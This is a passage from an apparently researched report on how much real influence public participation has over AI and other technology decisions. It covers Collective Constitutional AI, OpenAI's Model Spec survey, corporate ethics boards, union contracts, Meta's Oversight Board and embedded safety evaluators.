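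Oakland is a harder problem for the theory because Pandey and Saxena count both its success and its failure as support, which makes the theory hard to prove wrong. Oakland is the one place where participation had legal force, and they treat it as a "partial escape" that clarifies the trap. When the police allegedly withheld documents, Pandey and Saxena took that as the trap reappearing at a higher level.

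They say they would be wrong if a good design process had even once given a community real accountability over a working public AI system without outside legal authority. They found no such case. Amsterdam doesn't qualify, because the Participation Council didn't cause the decision to stop and the model never got past a pilot. But such a case would mainly refute the claim that participants need legal authority. It wouldn't show whether record-keeping is what weakens participants who lack it. To test that, researchers could compare recordings of public meetings with the official summaries, then check whether agencies whose summaries preserve refusals are more likely to drop a system.

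Pandey and Saxena also argue that repeatedly asking people for testimony without a real response harms them, apart from any harm the system does, by wearing down their ability to act politically. Their main evidence is Petty's remark, after years of campaigning, that she was "beyond exhausted". The idea is plausible and fits the frustration effect found in psychology experiments, but Petty is only one campaigner, and her exhaustion may have come from the years of unpaid work rather than the lack of a real response.

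Their recommendation that agencies publish demands not to deploy a system is sensible even if the theory is wrong. It would take little effort, and an agency that had to report, for example, that eleven of fourteen speakers asked it not to buy a system would find it harder to describe the meeting as a show of support.

### Why two surveys of participatory AI disagree

Four cases can't show how common any of this is, and two larger collections appear to disagree. Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, found that participation in AI projects was mostly consultation. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, found that stronger forms of participation dominate.

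Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers whose authors said they had used participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. All 80 projects involved participants in designing the user interface, such as how a system explains its results. Only eight let them shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing which features it used. In 74 projects, the project leaders chose the participants. Most projects consulted people once. One interviewee said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," and added that this was better than nothing.

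None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI, but Delgado and colleagues note that these were AI projects by definition. If residents had persuaded a team to drop its algorithm and hire more caseworkers instead, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, and the search would have missed the project. The interviews are better evidence on this point, because the researchers and practitioners said they could often discuss with participants only how an organization would use AI, not whether it would.

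Of the 131 projects in Mushkani's atlas, 39 are community-led, 26 are co-design projects and 22 involve participatory governance, together making up two-thirds of the total. Only six are public consultations. This is mainly because the atlas includes only projects for which public documents describe a way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions about the system. Mushkani excluded projects that merely tested a product on users. Many of the 80 projects would probably not have qualified.

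If 1,000 projects were billed as participatory, and 900 only asked for opinions while 100 shared some control, a fair sample would show that 90% merely consult. A collection limited to projects with documented influence would leave out almost all of the 900 and make shared control look normal, even though both the sample and the collection could be accurate about the projects they include.

The two collections also cover different kinds of projects. Delgado and colleagues searched computer science publications, where a typical project is a university team designing a tool. Mushkani looked mainly at public, civic and humanitarian projects, and added cases to cover more forms of governance, including city algorithm registers and language tools that Indigenous communities control. Practice may also have improved, since 96 of the atlas's projects began in 2021 or later, but the collections are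 too different to show a trend. Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census and gives 25 of its records the lowest evidence grade. Delgado and colleagues are the better guide to what usually happens when someone announces a participatory AI project, at least for research projects. The atlas is more useful for finding examples of stronger arrangements.

Despite their differences, both studies found that participants rarely helped shape the model. Delgado and colleagues found that participants influenced it in 10% of projects. Mushkani recorded participation in model development in nine of 131 projects (7%) and in model training in 16 (12%). Compared with these projects, Amsterdam's Participation Council had an unusually direct effect when it got age removed from Smart Check.

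## Can outsiders bind the companies that build AI?

Amsterdam's benefit recipients could at least take their objections to elected politicians. The companies that build the most powerful AI models answer mainly to their owners. These companies have to obey the law, but outsiders rarely have a right to help decide what a model should refuse to do or whether a company should build the next one. Outsiders take part when a company invites them or when they can pressure it to include them.

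### What companies want from participation

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Most saw public participation as a way to make AI better for society. Some also saw it as good business, since a company that listens to people can build products they want, and others complained that shareholders would accept only this business argument. The interviewees could name many methods of participation but had used few. They most often mentioned asking for feedback on a product, generally from experts.

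Groves and colleagues concluded that participation at these companies gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. One interviewee recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Participation took time and money, no team was clearly responsible for it, and publishing the results could hurt a company's reputation or reveal its methods. General-purpose models made participation harder because it is difficult to ask people about a system with thousands of possible uses.

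Twelve interviews are too few to represent an industry, and the sample probably makes companies look more participatory than they were, because the researchers mostly approached people who were already interested in participation.

ChatGPT came out halfway through those interviews. OpenAI and Anthropic have since each consulted about a thousand people on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) calls "increasing legitimacy" a key goal of this work. Whether the rules deserve that legitimacy depends on how much the public could change them.

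### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. Developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and during training a model compares possible answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. A different list therefore produces a somewhat different model. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology, asked members of the public to supply the principles. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how it worked:

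1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI.
2. Participants voted on short statements about how an AI should behave, starting with 21 that the researchers had written. After 30 votes they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.
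3. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275.
4. Software divided the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and the researchers ranked the statements by their support in both groups.
5. The researchers took statements from the top until they had 95 different ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to a model.
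6. They trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

The ranking scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement backed by 95% of one group but only 30% of the other would score 0.95 × 0.30, or about 0.29, below the roughly 0.72 needed for inclusion. It would fail even if the first group were twice as large as the second, so that 73% of all participants agreed.

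*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, considers the exercise a step toward more democratic AI but objects that it is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection, because neither group could outvote the other. But the formula protects only groups that the software can detect from their votes. If 50 participants were blind and spread across both groups, the sighted majority in each group could reject a statement that mattered a great deal to the blind participants.

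The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The models they produced were similar in ability but not in every other respect:

| Test | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
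| School math | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Social stereotypes | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |
| Match with Americans' political opinions | 2–3 points lower for every political group | Higher |
| Raters' view of helpfulness | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Raters' view of harmlessness | Slightly worse | Slightly better, by a barely significant margin |

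The model that followed principles from a cross-section of Americans answered less like Americans than the other model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because participants had asked for impartiality, so the model more often declined to give political opinions. But it was more willing to answer when a controversy had a factual answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to respond.

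Since the two models differed only in their constitutions, comparing them measures the participants' influence better than almost any public consultation allows. But the researchers set the agenda. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because new principles couldn't give a model that ability. They also left conflicts between principles for the model to resolve, although most hard cases involve such conflicts. Nobody asked the participants whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model.

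Anthropic used the public's constitution as a whole only in research. When it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the models' constitution. So the participants had a very small influence on a product. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the company's reasoning. Its staff wrote the document after asking outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and did not repeat the public vote.

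### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec that sets out how its models should behave. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of writing such rules. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and in August it published the results of a larger effort to compare public opinion with the Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. OpenAI showed each person between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, without reading the Spec. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec.

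The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, which OpenAI took as a sign that they largely agreed with the Spec. Like an acceptance rate, this figure doesn't measure influence, and it is hard to interpret even as a measure of agreement. If it counts pairs of answers, someone who ranked them at random would agree half the time. The rankings also came from a single model applying the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that this model had already been trained on human preference data.

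The disagreements were more useful. They were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a model turned them into proposed changes to the Spec, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not adopt the changes that would have let ChatGPT write political messages tailored to particular people or erotica for adults.

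OpenAI had a fair reason to be careful about political messages. Someone judging a single campaign letter may see nothing wrong with it, but a rule allowing it could also let a campaign send a different letter to every voter in the country. With a longer process, OpenAI could have explained that risk to the participants and asked them again. It didn't do this, or check whether they agreed with the changes it had drawn from their answers. It also said it was less likely to change higher-ranked rules in the Spec, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

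The participants' wishes on erotica may have made no difference. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, but the company later postponed the change. Altman said the plan was about treating adults like adults and didn't mention the survey.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in collective alignment. It has also published the participants' answers so that other researchers can check how it interpreted them. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has given participants a right to be consulted again or to reject a rule.

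### Advisers who can quit

Companies have also appointed outside experts to advise them, as governments do. On March 26, 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member stepped down. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

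The council had no time to influence anything, so the case provides little evidence about whether Google would have listened to it. The employees had no seats on the council, but they got what they wanted in just over a week. Google needed them to keep working, and a council that people didn't respect would not have helped the company.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test because its ethics board had been working since 2018. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In the spring of 2022, the board voted eight to four against even a small police trial of a drone armed with a Taser. On June 2, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a plan to put such drones in schools. Board members had begged the company not to.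 Within days, nine of the twelve board members had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

Advisers have some power because they can resign publicly and withdraw the credibility their reputations gave the company. A company that has told customers about its independent ethics board will find it awkward to explain why most of the members have left. But the Axon board members could resign only once, and those who did lost their access to the company's plans. Axon set up a new advisory council later that year and chose its members. The resignations also came amid a wider outcry about armed drones in schools, so we can't tell how much they contributed to the pause.

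Threatening to resign may influence a company more than resigning does, if executives take the threat seriously and drop a plan before announcing it. Smith evidently didn't expect the resignations or thought the drone was worth them. A company can also later abandon advice it accepted. In December 2025, for example, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that recognize faces.

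### What writers and German employees can enforce

Employees have an advantage over advisers, because a company can replace an ethics board more easily than its workforce. In 2023, about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract that their union, the Writers Guild of America, won from the studios includes these terms:

- A studio can't treat text generated by AI as the work of a writer or as source material for a script.
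- It has to tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.
- It can't require a writer to use AI, and a writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.

The first rule matters because writers usually earn less for rewriting a script than for writing an original one. Without it, a studio could quickly generate a poor first draft and hire a writer to fix it at the lower rate. If a studio breaks the rules, the guild can take it to arbitration and get a binding decision. By contrast, OpenAI can rewrite a principle in the Model Spec when it likes.

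The writers didn't get everything they wanted. The contract left open whether studios may use scripts to train AI, and the guild only reserved the right to argue that they may not. The contract also lasted just three years, so the writers had to be ready to bargain for its terms again.

Actors have since won further protections from other employers. In July 2025, after a strike of almost a year, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA agreed a contract with video game companies. The contract requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica, and performers can suspend that consent during a strike so that a company can't use the replicas to keep working without them.

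German employees can get a say over AI without going on strike. Under the Works Constitution Act, staff at a workplace with at least five employees can elect a works council. An employer needs the council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance, which covers a great deal of workplace software. If they can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with a neutral chair and an equal number of members appointed by each side. The council can therefore delay a system and negotiate changes, but it can't block the system forever.

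Since 2021, a works council that must assess an AI system has also been able to bring in an expert at the employer's expense. New York's task force on algorithms had no comparable right.

The right covers monitoring, not AI in general. In January 2024, a labor court in Hamburg ruled that a company could let its staff use ChatGPT without the works council's agreement, because the employees used private accounts and the company couldn't see what they did there. Fewer than half of private-sector employees in Germany have a works council. It is also easier to find out what the law allows than how often councils have used it to change an AI system.

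Both sets of rights show that people outside management can bind a company, but they mostly bind companies that use AI rather than build it. A studio that breaks its contract will face the guild in arbitration, but the chatbot's developer has no agreement with the writers. The rights also belong to employees, so a works council can negotiate over software that scores call-center staff, but not on behalf of the customers whom the same software puts at the back of the queue.

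### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given outsiders binding power over some of its decisions. Its Oversight Board, which began hearing cases in October 2020, is made up mostly of lawyers, academics, journalists and human rights experts. They decide whether the company was right to remove a particular post or leave it up, and Meta must carry out the ruling unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which the company must respond to within 60 days but may reject. Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who helped to choose the other members. It funds the board through a trust, so it can't simply cut off the money after an unwelcome ruling.

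One case shows the difference between the two powers. In June 2023, the board ruled on a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

The board's advice can still have an effect. In February 2024 it considered a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden. Meta had left it up because its rules on manipulated media covered only videos made with AI that showed people saying things they hadn't said. The board agreed that the video could stay but called the rules incoherent, and recommended labeling manipulated content instead of removing so much of it. Two months later, Meta announced it would label far more AI-generated content, and credited the board's feedback. The board probably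 influenced the decision, although Meta had also surveyed users and faced pressure to act before that year's American election.

Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company's decisions on individual posts, but this binding power covers very little of what Meta does. Users sent the board about 400,000 appeals in 2023, and it decided around fifty cases. The board also can't stop Meta from changing its rules. When Meta ended its fact-checking program in the United States and relaxed its rules on hate speech in January 2025, the board could only complain afterward that the company had acted hastily. It has no say over how Meta trains its AI models.

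### Inspectors by invitation

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside experts work inside the companies to check how safely they develop AI. In September, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But both companies then sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

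Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A month later, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of them have described their terms in detail. Transluce did so in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Apollo Research did so in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

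| | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can reveal about the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Non-public information, but Anthropic can't veto the conclusions | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and any results about models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |
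| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable; also what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How the cuts affected its conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |

The right to describe the gaps has already proved useful. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the supporting evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could have helped its competitors. Readers therefore still have to trust METR's judgment, but they know to what extent.

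OpenAI's evaluators have less access than Altman suggested when he promised "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The full version of its report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

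Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't take away, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Evaluators could still embarrass a company by leaving, as Axon's advisers did. Even complete access would not oblige a company to act on what they found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

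Even a strong version of this arrangement wouldn't be public participation. The companies choose the evaluators for their technical skill, and the evaluators check whether a company's claims about safety are true. They have no mandate to say which risks the public should accept, or who should benefit from a model that passes every test. Their reports could provide the reliable facts that the Ugandan patients lacked to people who want a say in those questions. A regulator or a union could use an evaluator's findings to demand changes, but only if the company left enough of the evidence in the report.

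## Which design features go with real influence?

METR can only tell readers that Anthropic removed evidence, whereas the Writers Guild can enforce its AI terms. The guild has a right to information, money for lawyers, and thousands of members who have already gone on strike. A city that wants its residents' panel to have influence needs to know which of these features matter most and whether any works without the others.

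### What hundreds of cases have in common

A single case can't show which design features go with real influence, so several teams have pooled many cases. *Evaluating Dispute Resolution as an Approach to Public Participation* (Beierle and Cayford, 2001) draws on 239 published case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions. Researchers read each one and scored it on more than 100 attributes, usually as low, medium or high. About half the cases were "dispute resolution", in which a small group negotiates toward an agreement. The others were hearings, workshops and advisory committees that didn't seek consensus.

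The negotiated processes scored high more often on all five of the study's goals, including getting public values into the decision, the goal closest to influence. Many negotiators were writing agreements that bound their own organizations, while most agencies that held hearings made little commitment to share authority. This fits the idea that shared authority produces influence. But the negotiators also deliberated more intensively and tended to be experienced representatives of organized groups, and either difference could explain their success.

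The benefits also went mostly to the participants. In 36% of the 73 negotiated cases that resolved a conflict, leaving out certain people or issues had made agreement easier. Near Rochester, New York, 11 stakeholders picked by the state's conservation agency had plenty of influence, since the state adopted the deer-control plan they agreed on. Opponents of the plan had little influence until they got a court injunction that delayed it. Someone also left fake pipe bombs at the homes of two families that supported the plan.

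In *Does stakeholder participation improve environmental governance?*, a team based at Leuphana University in Germany (Newig, Challies and colleagues) analyzed a larger collection of 305 environmental decisions from 22 Western democracies. They measured how intensively participants and organizers communicated, how far participants could shape the decision, and how well the process represented different groups. Participants' power over the decision was the most stable predictor of strong environmental protections in the resulting plan, permit or agreement.

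This held even after they accounted for what the agency in charge had wanted. In an earlier analysis, *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, Jager, Challies and colleagues found that most correlations between participation and strong protections largely disappeared after this adjustment. Agencies that already favored the environment also tended to run more participatory processes. Delegated power was one of the few features that still had a significant effect.

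Strong environmental protection isn't the same as influence, though. A panel of loggers could use a veto to weaken a plan. Newig and colleagues also found that participants' own attitudes toward the environment strongly predicted the result, as we would expect if participants were affecting decisions. But the same pattern could appear if an agency picked participants who already agreed with it.

Agencies can also weaken what participants produce. *From Participation to Policy-Making*, by Challies, Newig and colleagues, reported preliminary results from the same collection on how binding decisions compared with the agreements behind them. The decisions were slightly less protective, but they matched the agreements more closely when organizers had drawn heavily on participants' knowledge. The team found no significant effect for the other process features it tested, including delegated power.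 So the evidence that delegated power matters is stronger for what a process produces than for what the government finally does with it.

*Social Accountability* (Fox, 2015) re-examined 25 quantitative evaluations, mostly from poorer countries, of attempts to make governments answer to citizens. Some projects relied on "voice" alone, usually by giving people information and hoping they would complain. Others added "teeth", Fox's word for the state's capacity to respond to complaints, for example through audits or a law with penalties. Voice alone had mixed results, while voice with teeth looked much more promising.

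Fox says that the successful cases don't prove a general rule. One of them, the first Ugandan clinic trial, now looks weaker because the larger trial did not reproduce its main results.

### Taking part before the main choice

Plans get harder to change as they advance. An agency that hasn't yet invited bids for a fraud-detection system can drop it with little more than an internal memo. Once it has signed a contract, it may owe the vendor a cancellation fee and have to explain the waste to reporters. People who take part early can also add options, including not deploying the system.

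The National Academies' *Practice*, an American review of research on environmental participation, concluded that processes are more likely to succeed when people help define the problem and design the process. But almost all the studies examined cases after they had finished. Processes that start early also tend to be broader, more intensive and more influential, so it is hard to tell which feature accounts for their success.

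In one of the field experiments on Fox's list, Abigail Barr and colleagues worked with 100 primary schools in Uganda, where school committees used scorecards to monitor their schools. Some committees, chosen at random, got a ready-made scorecard, and others decided what theirs should measure. Only the scorecards that committees designed clearly raised pupils' test scores and reduced teachers' absences. Control over the agenda therefore seems to matter in itself, although choosing what goes on a scorecard is a much smaller power than choosing whether to buy a system.

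Inviting people early doesn't guarantee them influence. Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients while it was still developing its model, and went ahead after they told it to stop. Tucson's residents came in late and still won the annexation vote, because the developer needed the council's consent. Early participation probably helps mainly because the decision is still open, and people who can block a decision depend less on being involved early. There is moderate support for letting participants help define the problem, but the support for including "do not deploy" among the options comes only from individual cases.

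### When the law requires participation first

If a decision is invalid without participation, officials who skip participation risk having a court overturn it. Participants get a period during which officials cannot proceed, and they can go to court if officials proceed anyway.

Canadian courts can enforce the government's duty to consult Indigenous peoples before it makes a decision that could harm their rights. In August 2018, the Federal Court of Appeal quashed the approval of an expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline, partly because officials had mostly written down First Nations' concerns instead of discussing them. The government consulted them again, strengthened some of the project's conditions and approved it again ten months after the ruling. The court upheld the second approval in 2020 and said that the duty to consult doesn't give Indigenous peoples a veto. The expanded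 pipeline opened in 2024.

So the rule forced a delay and some concessions but didn't stop the project. The court did at least look at whether the consultation was a real exchange, whereas many laws only let a judge check that an agency gave notice and held a hearing, which it can do without listening. Pandey and Saxena add that compliance with any legal requirement to consult people has to be documented and verified, so these requirements favor participation that is easy to document.

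There is good evidence that a legal precondition can delay a decision, but much less evidence that it changes the outcome. A precondition is most useful when delay is expensive or when the approving body might refuse, as Oakland's council did when it banned face recognition.

### Power to delay or refuse

People who can delay a decision can bargain over it. Suppose a residents' board can delay a software vendor's contract by six months, and each month of delay costs the vendor $50,000. The vendor then saves money by accepting any change that costs less than $300,000. If the board can only advise, the vendor has no such reason to accept even a $5,000 change.

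Apart from the Leuphana results, the best evidence comes from India, which has reserved a third of village council leaderships for women since the 1990s. The reserved posts rotate among villages almost at random. In a 2004 study of 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo found that councils with a reserved post invested more in what local women had asked officials for, particularly drinking water. Villages didn't get a reserved post because their women were already powerful, so the post itself must have made the difference.

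An elected village leader isn't an outside participant, and she holds more power than any panel on AI is likely to get. But the study shows that giving authority to a group that had little power can change decisions.

Participants can also fail to use their authority. The Model Cities residents in OSTI's study wrote conventional plans because they lacked time and expert help. Even so, the power to delay or refuse has the strongest evidence of any feature here linking it to real influence, because both large case collections and a near-random comparison support the link.

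### Information that people can act on

A person who doesn't know that a system exists, or how often it is wrong, can hardly argue against it. Many reformers have also assumed that people will act once they have the facts.

In the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues tested whether they could get parents more involved with public schools through village education committees. Each committee consisted of the head teacher, the elected village head and three parents chosen by local officials. A quarter of the parents listed as members denied being members, and 92% of villagers had never heard of the committee. The researchers held meetings and told parents how well local children were learning. Parents came but didn't become any more involved.

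Fox objects that this barely tested participation, because the committees weren't independent and the parents never took collective action. His objection is fair, though plans to publish algorithms' error rates often rest on the same assumption.

A second Indian experiment had a much better result. Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto followed poor applicants for ration cards, which entitle people to cheap food. Bureaucrats ignored most of them, but some applicants also used India's Right to Information Act to ask about the status of their application and how long other applications had taken. They consistently succeeded, and only paying a bribe worked as well. Officials who ignore such a request can face a small fine, and the researchers suspect they also fear for their promotions.

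Unlike the figures in Uttar Pradesh, which pressured no one, the request pressured a particular official. But the applicants were asking for a benefit they were already entitled to, so the experiment doesn't show that information would help people change a policy. Together, the trials provide good evidence that information alone rarely shifts power, and more limited evidence that an enforceable right to information helps. New York's task force had neither the information nor an enforceable right to it.

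### Paid time and independent advice

Officials and vendors attend meetings as part of their jobs, while residents may lose wages or pay for childcare to be there. Residents also need someone who can check the other side's figures. Without that help, they end up like the public in Aalborg, where the stronger side supplied most of the facts.

Canada tried to correct this in the 1970s during an inquiry into a gas pipeline planned for the Mackenzie Valley in the far north. Thomas Berger, the judge who led it, arranged public funding for Indigenous organizations and environmental groups, which used it to pay for their own research and lawyers. He also held hearings in 35 communities. In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay and no pipeline at all across the northern Yukon. The government dropped the project, but Canada's energy regulator had also favored a different route, so the decision can't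 be credited to the funded groups alone.

Researchers have found a similar association in nature conservation. *Participation in protected area governance* (2023), a survey of published cases, lists long-term external support among the features of processes with good social and ecological results. It also lists devolving rights to local people, and the two may depend on each other.

GoBifo is a strong counterexample because it spent heavily on facilitators but barely changed who made decisions. The facilitators encouraged people to speak but didn't give them anything to bargain with. The evidence that paid time and advice increase influence is therefore weak when participants get nothing else. Both are probably still worth the money when participants have some power, because the experience of OSTI's residents shows what can happen without them.

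### A reasoned reply within a deadline

A duty to respond makes it harder for officials to ignore recommendations quietly. If they reject one, they have to give a reason, which critics can attack.

*Democracy in Practice*, Beierle and Cayford's full report on their 239 cases, identifies the agency's responsiveness as one of the factors associated with success. This is nearly circular as evidence for a duty to respond, because an agency that intends to listen will usually also reply well. American rulemaking offers better support, because the threat of a lawsuit makes officials take at least the strongest comments seriously. But their replies haven't stopped businesses from having more influence than other commenters.

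Without a penalty, officials can miss the deadline for responding, as the British government did with the human rights committee. The evidence that a duty to respond increases influence is weak, though a good reply can make influence easier to measure. In such a reply, officials would state for each recommendation whether the change was already planned, which document shows this, and who will carry it out by when. An acceptance rate based on these replies would be informative.

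### Monitoring after the decision

Promises are easy to make at the end of a consultation, when everyone is paying attention. Monitoring lets participants object when officials later break those promises. It is especially important for AI, because a vendor can update a model after the public has approved it.

In Olken's Indonesian road experiment, central audits cut missing money by a third, from about 24% of spending, yet they rarely led to official punishment. The audit findings were to be read out in the village, and Fox thinks officials were mainly afraid of their neighbors. He therefore disagrees with the many practitioners who cite the experiment as proof that central audits work and villagers' oversight doesn't. Indonesia later extended audits to more than 80% of projects in 70,000 villages, but Fox found no record of whether the public readings were extended too.

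Fox may be right, but the experiment can't confirm it because every village with an audit expected both the auditors and the reading. It is safer to conclude only that the combination worked.

India has tried something similar with "social audits", public hearings where rural workers check the official records of a government jobs program. According to Fox, the state of Andhra Pradesh held these hearings regularly and had less wage theft than states where politicians blocked or captured them. But Farzana Afridi and Vegard Iversen later found that repeated audits there hadn't reduced total irregularities and that officials seldom faced serious punishment. There is fairly good evidence that monitoring can make officials keep promises if somebody is ready to act on the findings. But monitoring is weak evidence that participants influenced those promises.

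### An organized group that can impose a cost

An advisory panel loses its power when it disbands, but a union, neighborhood organization or trade body is still there the next year and can strike, sue, campaign or withdraw its cooperation. Officials who know this may concede before anyone has to act.

Participants in the successful cases often had leverage of their own. In all but one of the Model Cities that shared significant power, residents had forced the city to share it, and the Hollywood writers won their AI terms after a strike. Pandey and Saxena point out that participatory design, the source of many AI projects' workshops, began the same way. In the UTOPIA project of the 1980s, Scandinavian print workers and researchers designed newspaper technology together, and the project produced a legal agreement backed by the workers' union. North American designers later adopted the workshops,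 usually without union involvement.

Nobody has created unions at random, but Menno Pradhan and colleagues tested a mild version of the idea in 520 Indonesian primary schools. They gave some school committees money or training, had others hold elections, and arranged for some to meet with the village council. Money and training did little for pupils' learning. Meetings with the council, especially when the committee had been elected, raised test scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The committees apparently needed an ally with authority more than skills.

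Organized groups also lose. Detroit's campaigners protested for months, but the city council still renewed the face recognition contract. Researchers and reporters also cover winning campaigns more than losing ones, so the published cases probably make organizing look more effective than it is. The evidence for this feature is broad and consistent, but almost none of it comes from randomly selected cases.

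### Do strong rules make groups strong?

Most of this evidence has the same weakness. Groups that are already strong tend to win strong rules, so a good rule may reflect their power rather than add to it. Oakland residents got their surveillance ordinance after they had beaten the city over the Domain Awareness Center, and they might have stopped other systems without it.

The resulting error can be large. In a hypothetical group of 100 cities, half have well-organized residents, who get their way 60% of the time. Residents of the other half get their way 20% of the time. A rule requiring the city to consult residents changes neither rate. But organized residents have won such a rule in 40 of their 50 cities, while only 10 of the other 50 cities have one.

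| | Cities with organized residents | Other cities | Residents get their way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 40 | 10 | 26 of 50 cities (52%) |
| Without the rule | 10 | 40 | 14 of 50 cities (28%) |

A researcher who compared the two rows would wrongly conclude that the rule nearly doubles residents' success. Controlling for how well organized residents are would remove the error, but organization is hard to measure from old case studies. Adjusting for agencies' goals, as the Leuphana team did, accounts for friendly agencies choosing participatory processes, which is a different problem.

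Random assignment solves both problems, and researchers have used it for some features:

- They have tested information in many trials, and monitoring in Indonesia and Uganda.
- They have varied control over a scorecard, seats on committees, voting rules, and meetings with a village council.
- India's rotation of council leaderships comes close to a random test of real authority.
- Nobody in these studies randomly varied a legal precondition for a government decision, a residents' veto over a technology, a duty to give reasons, or the existence of an organized constituency.

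The evidence on this list is uneven because researchers can easily randomize who receives a leaflet, but governments will rarely assign real power, such as a veto, at random. The features that seem to matter most therefore have the weakest evidence. The trials also compare villages, schools and clinics, not AI systems.

If a group weakens but its rule still works, the rule must be adding some influence of its own. New York's duty to disclose algorithmic tools is a small encouraging example, since it survived a mayor who abolished the post that the task force had recommended. Philadelphia is a discouraging example. Within a few years of its agreement with the city, the residents' organization was telling Arnstein how the city and HUD had taken back the power it had won, in an account published as *Maximum Feasible Manipulation*.

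Power and rules probably reinforce each other. A group uses its power to win a right to information, and that information helps it win the next dispute. If so, copying Oakland's ordinance into a city with no organized residents would have some effect, but less than it did in Oakland.

### A ledger for every contribution

Participants often can't prove that they changed anything, because nobody recorded which suggestion led to which change. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a machine-readable "participation ledger" that would keep this record.

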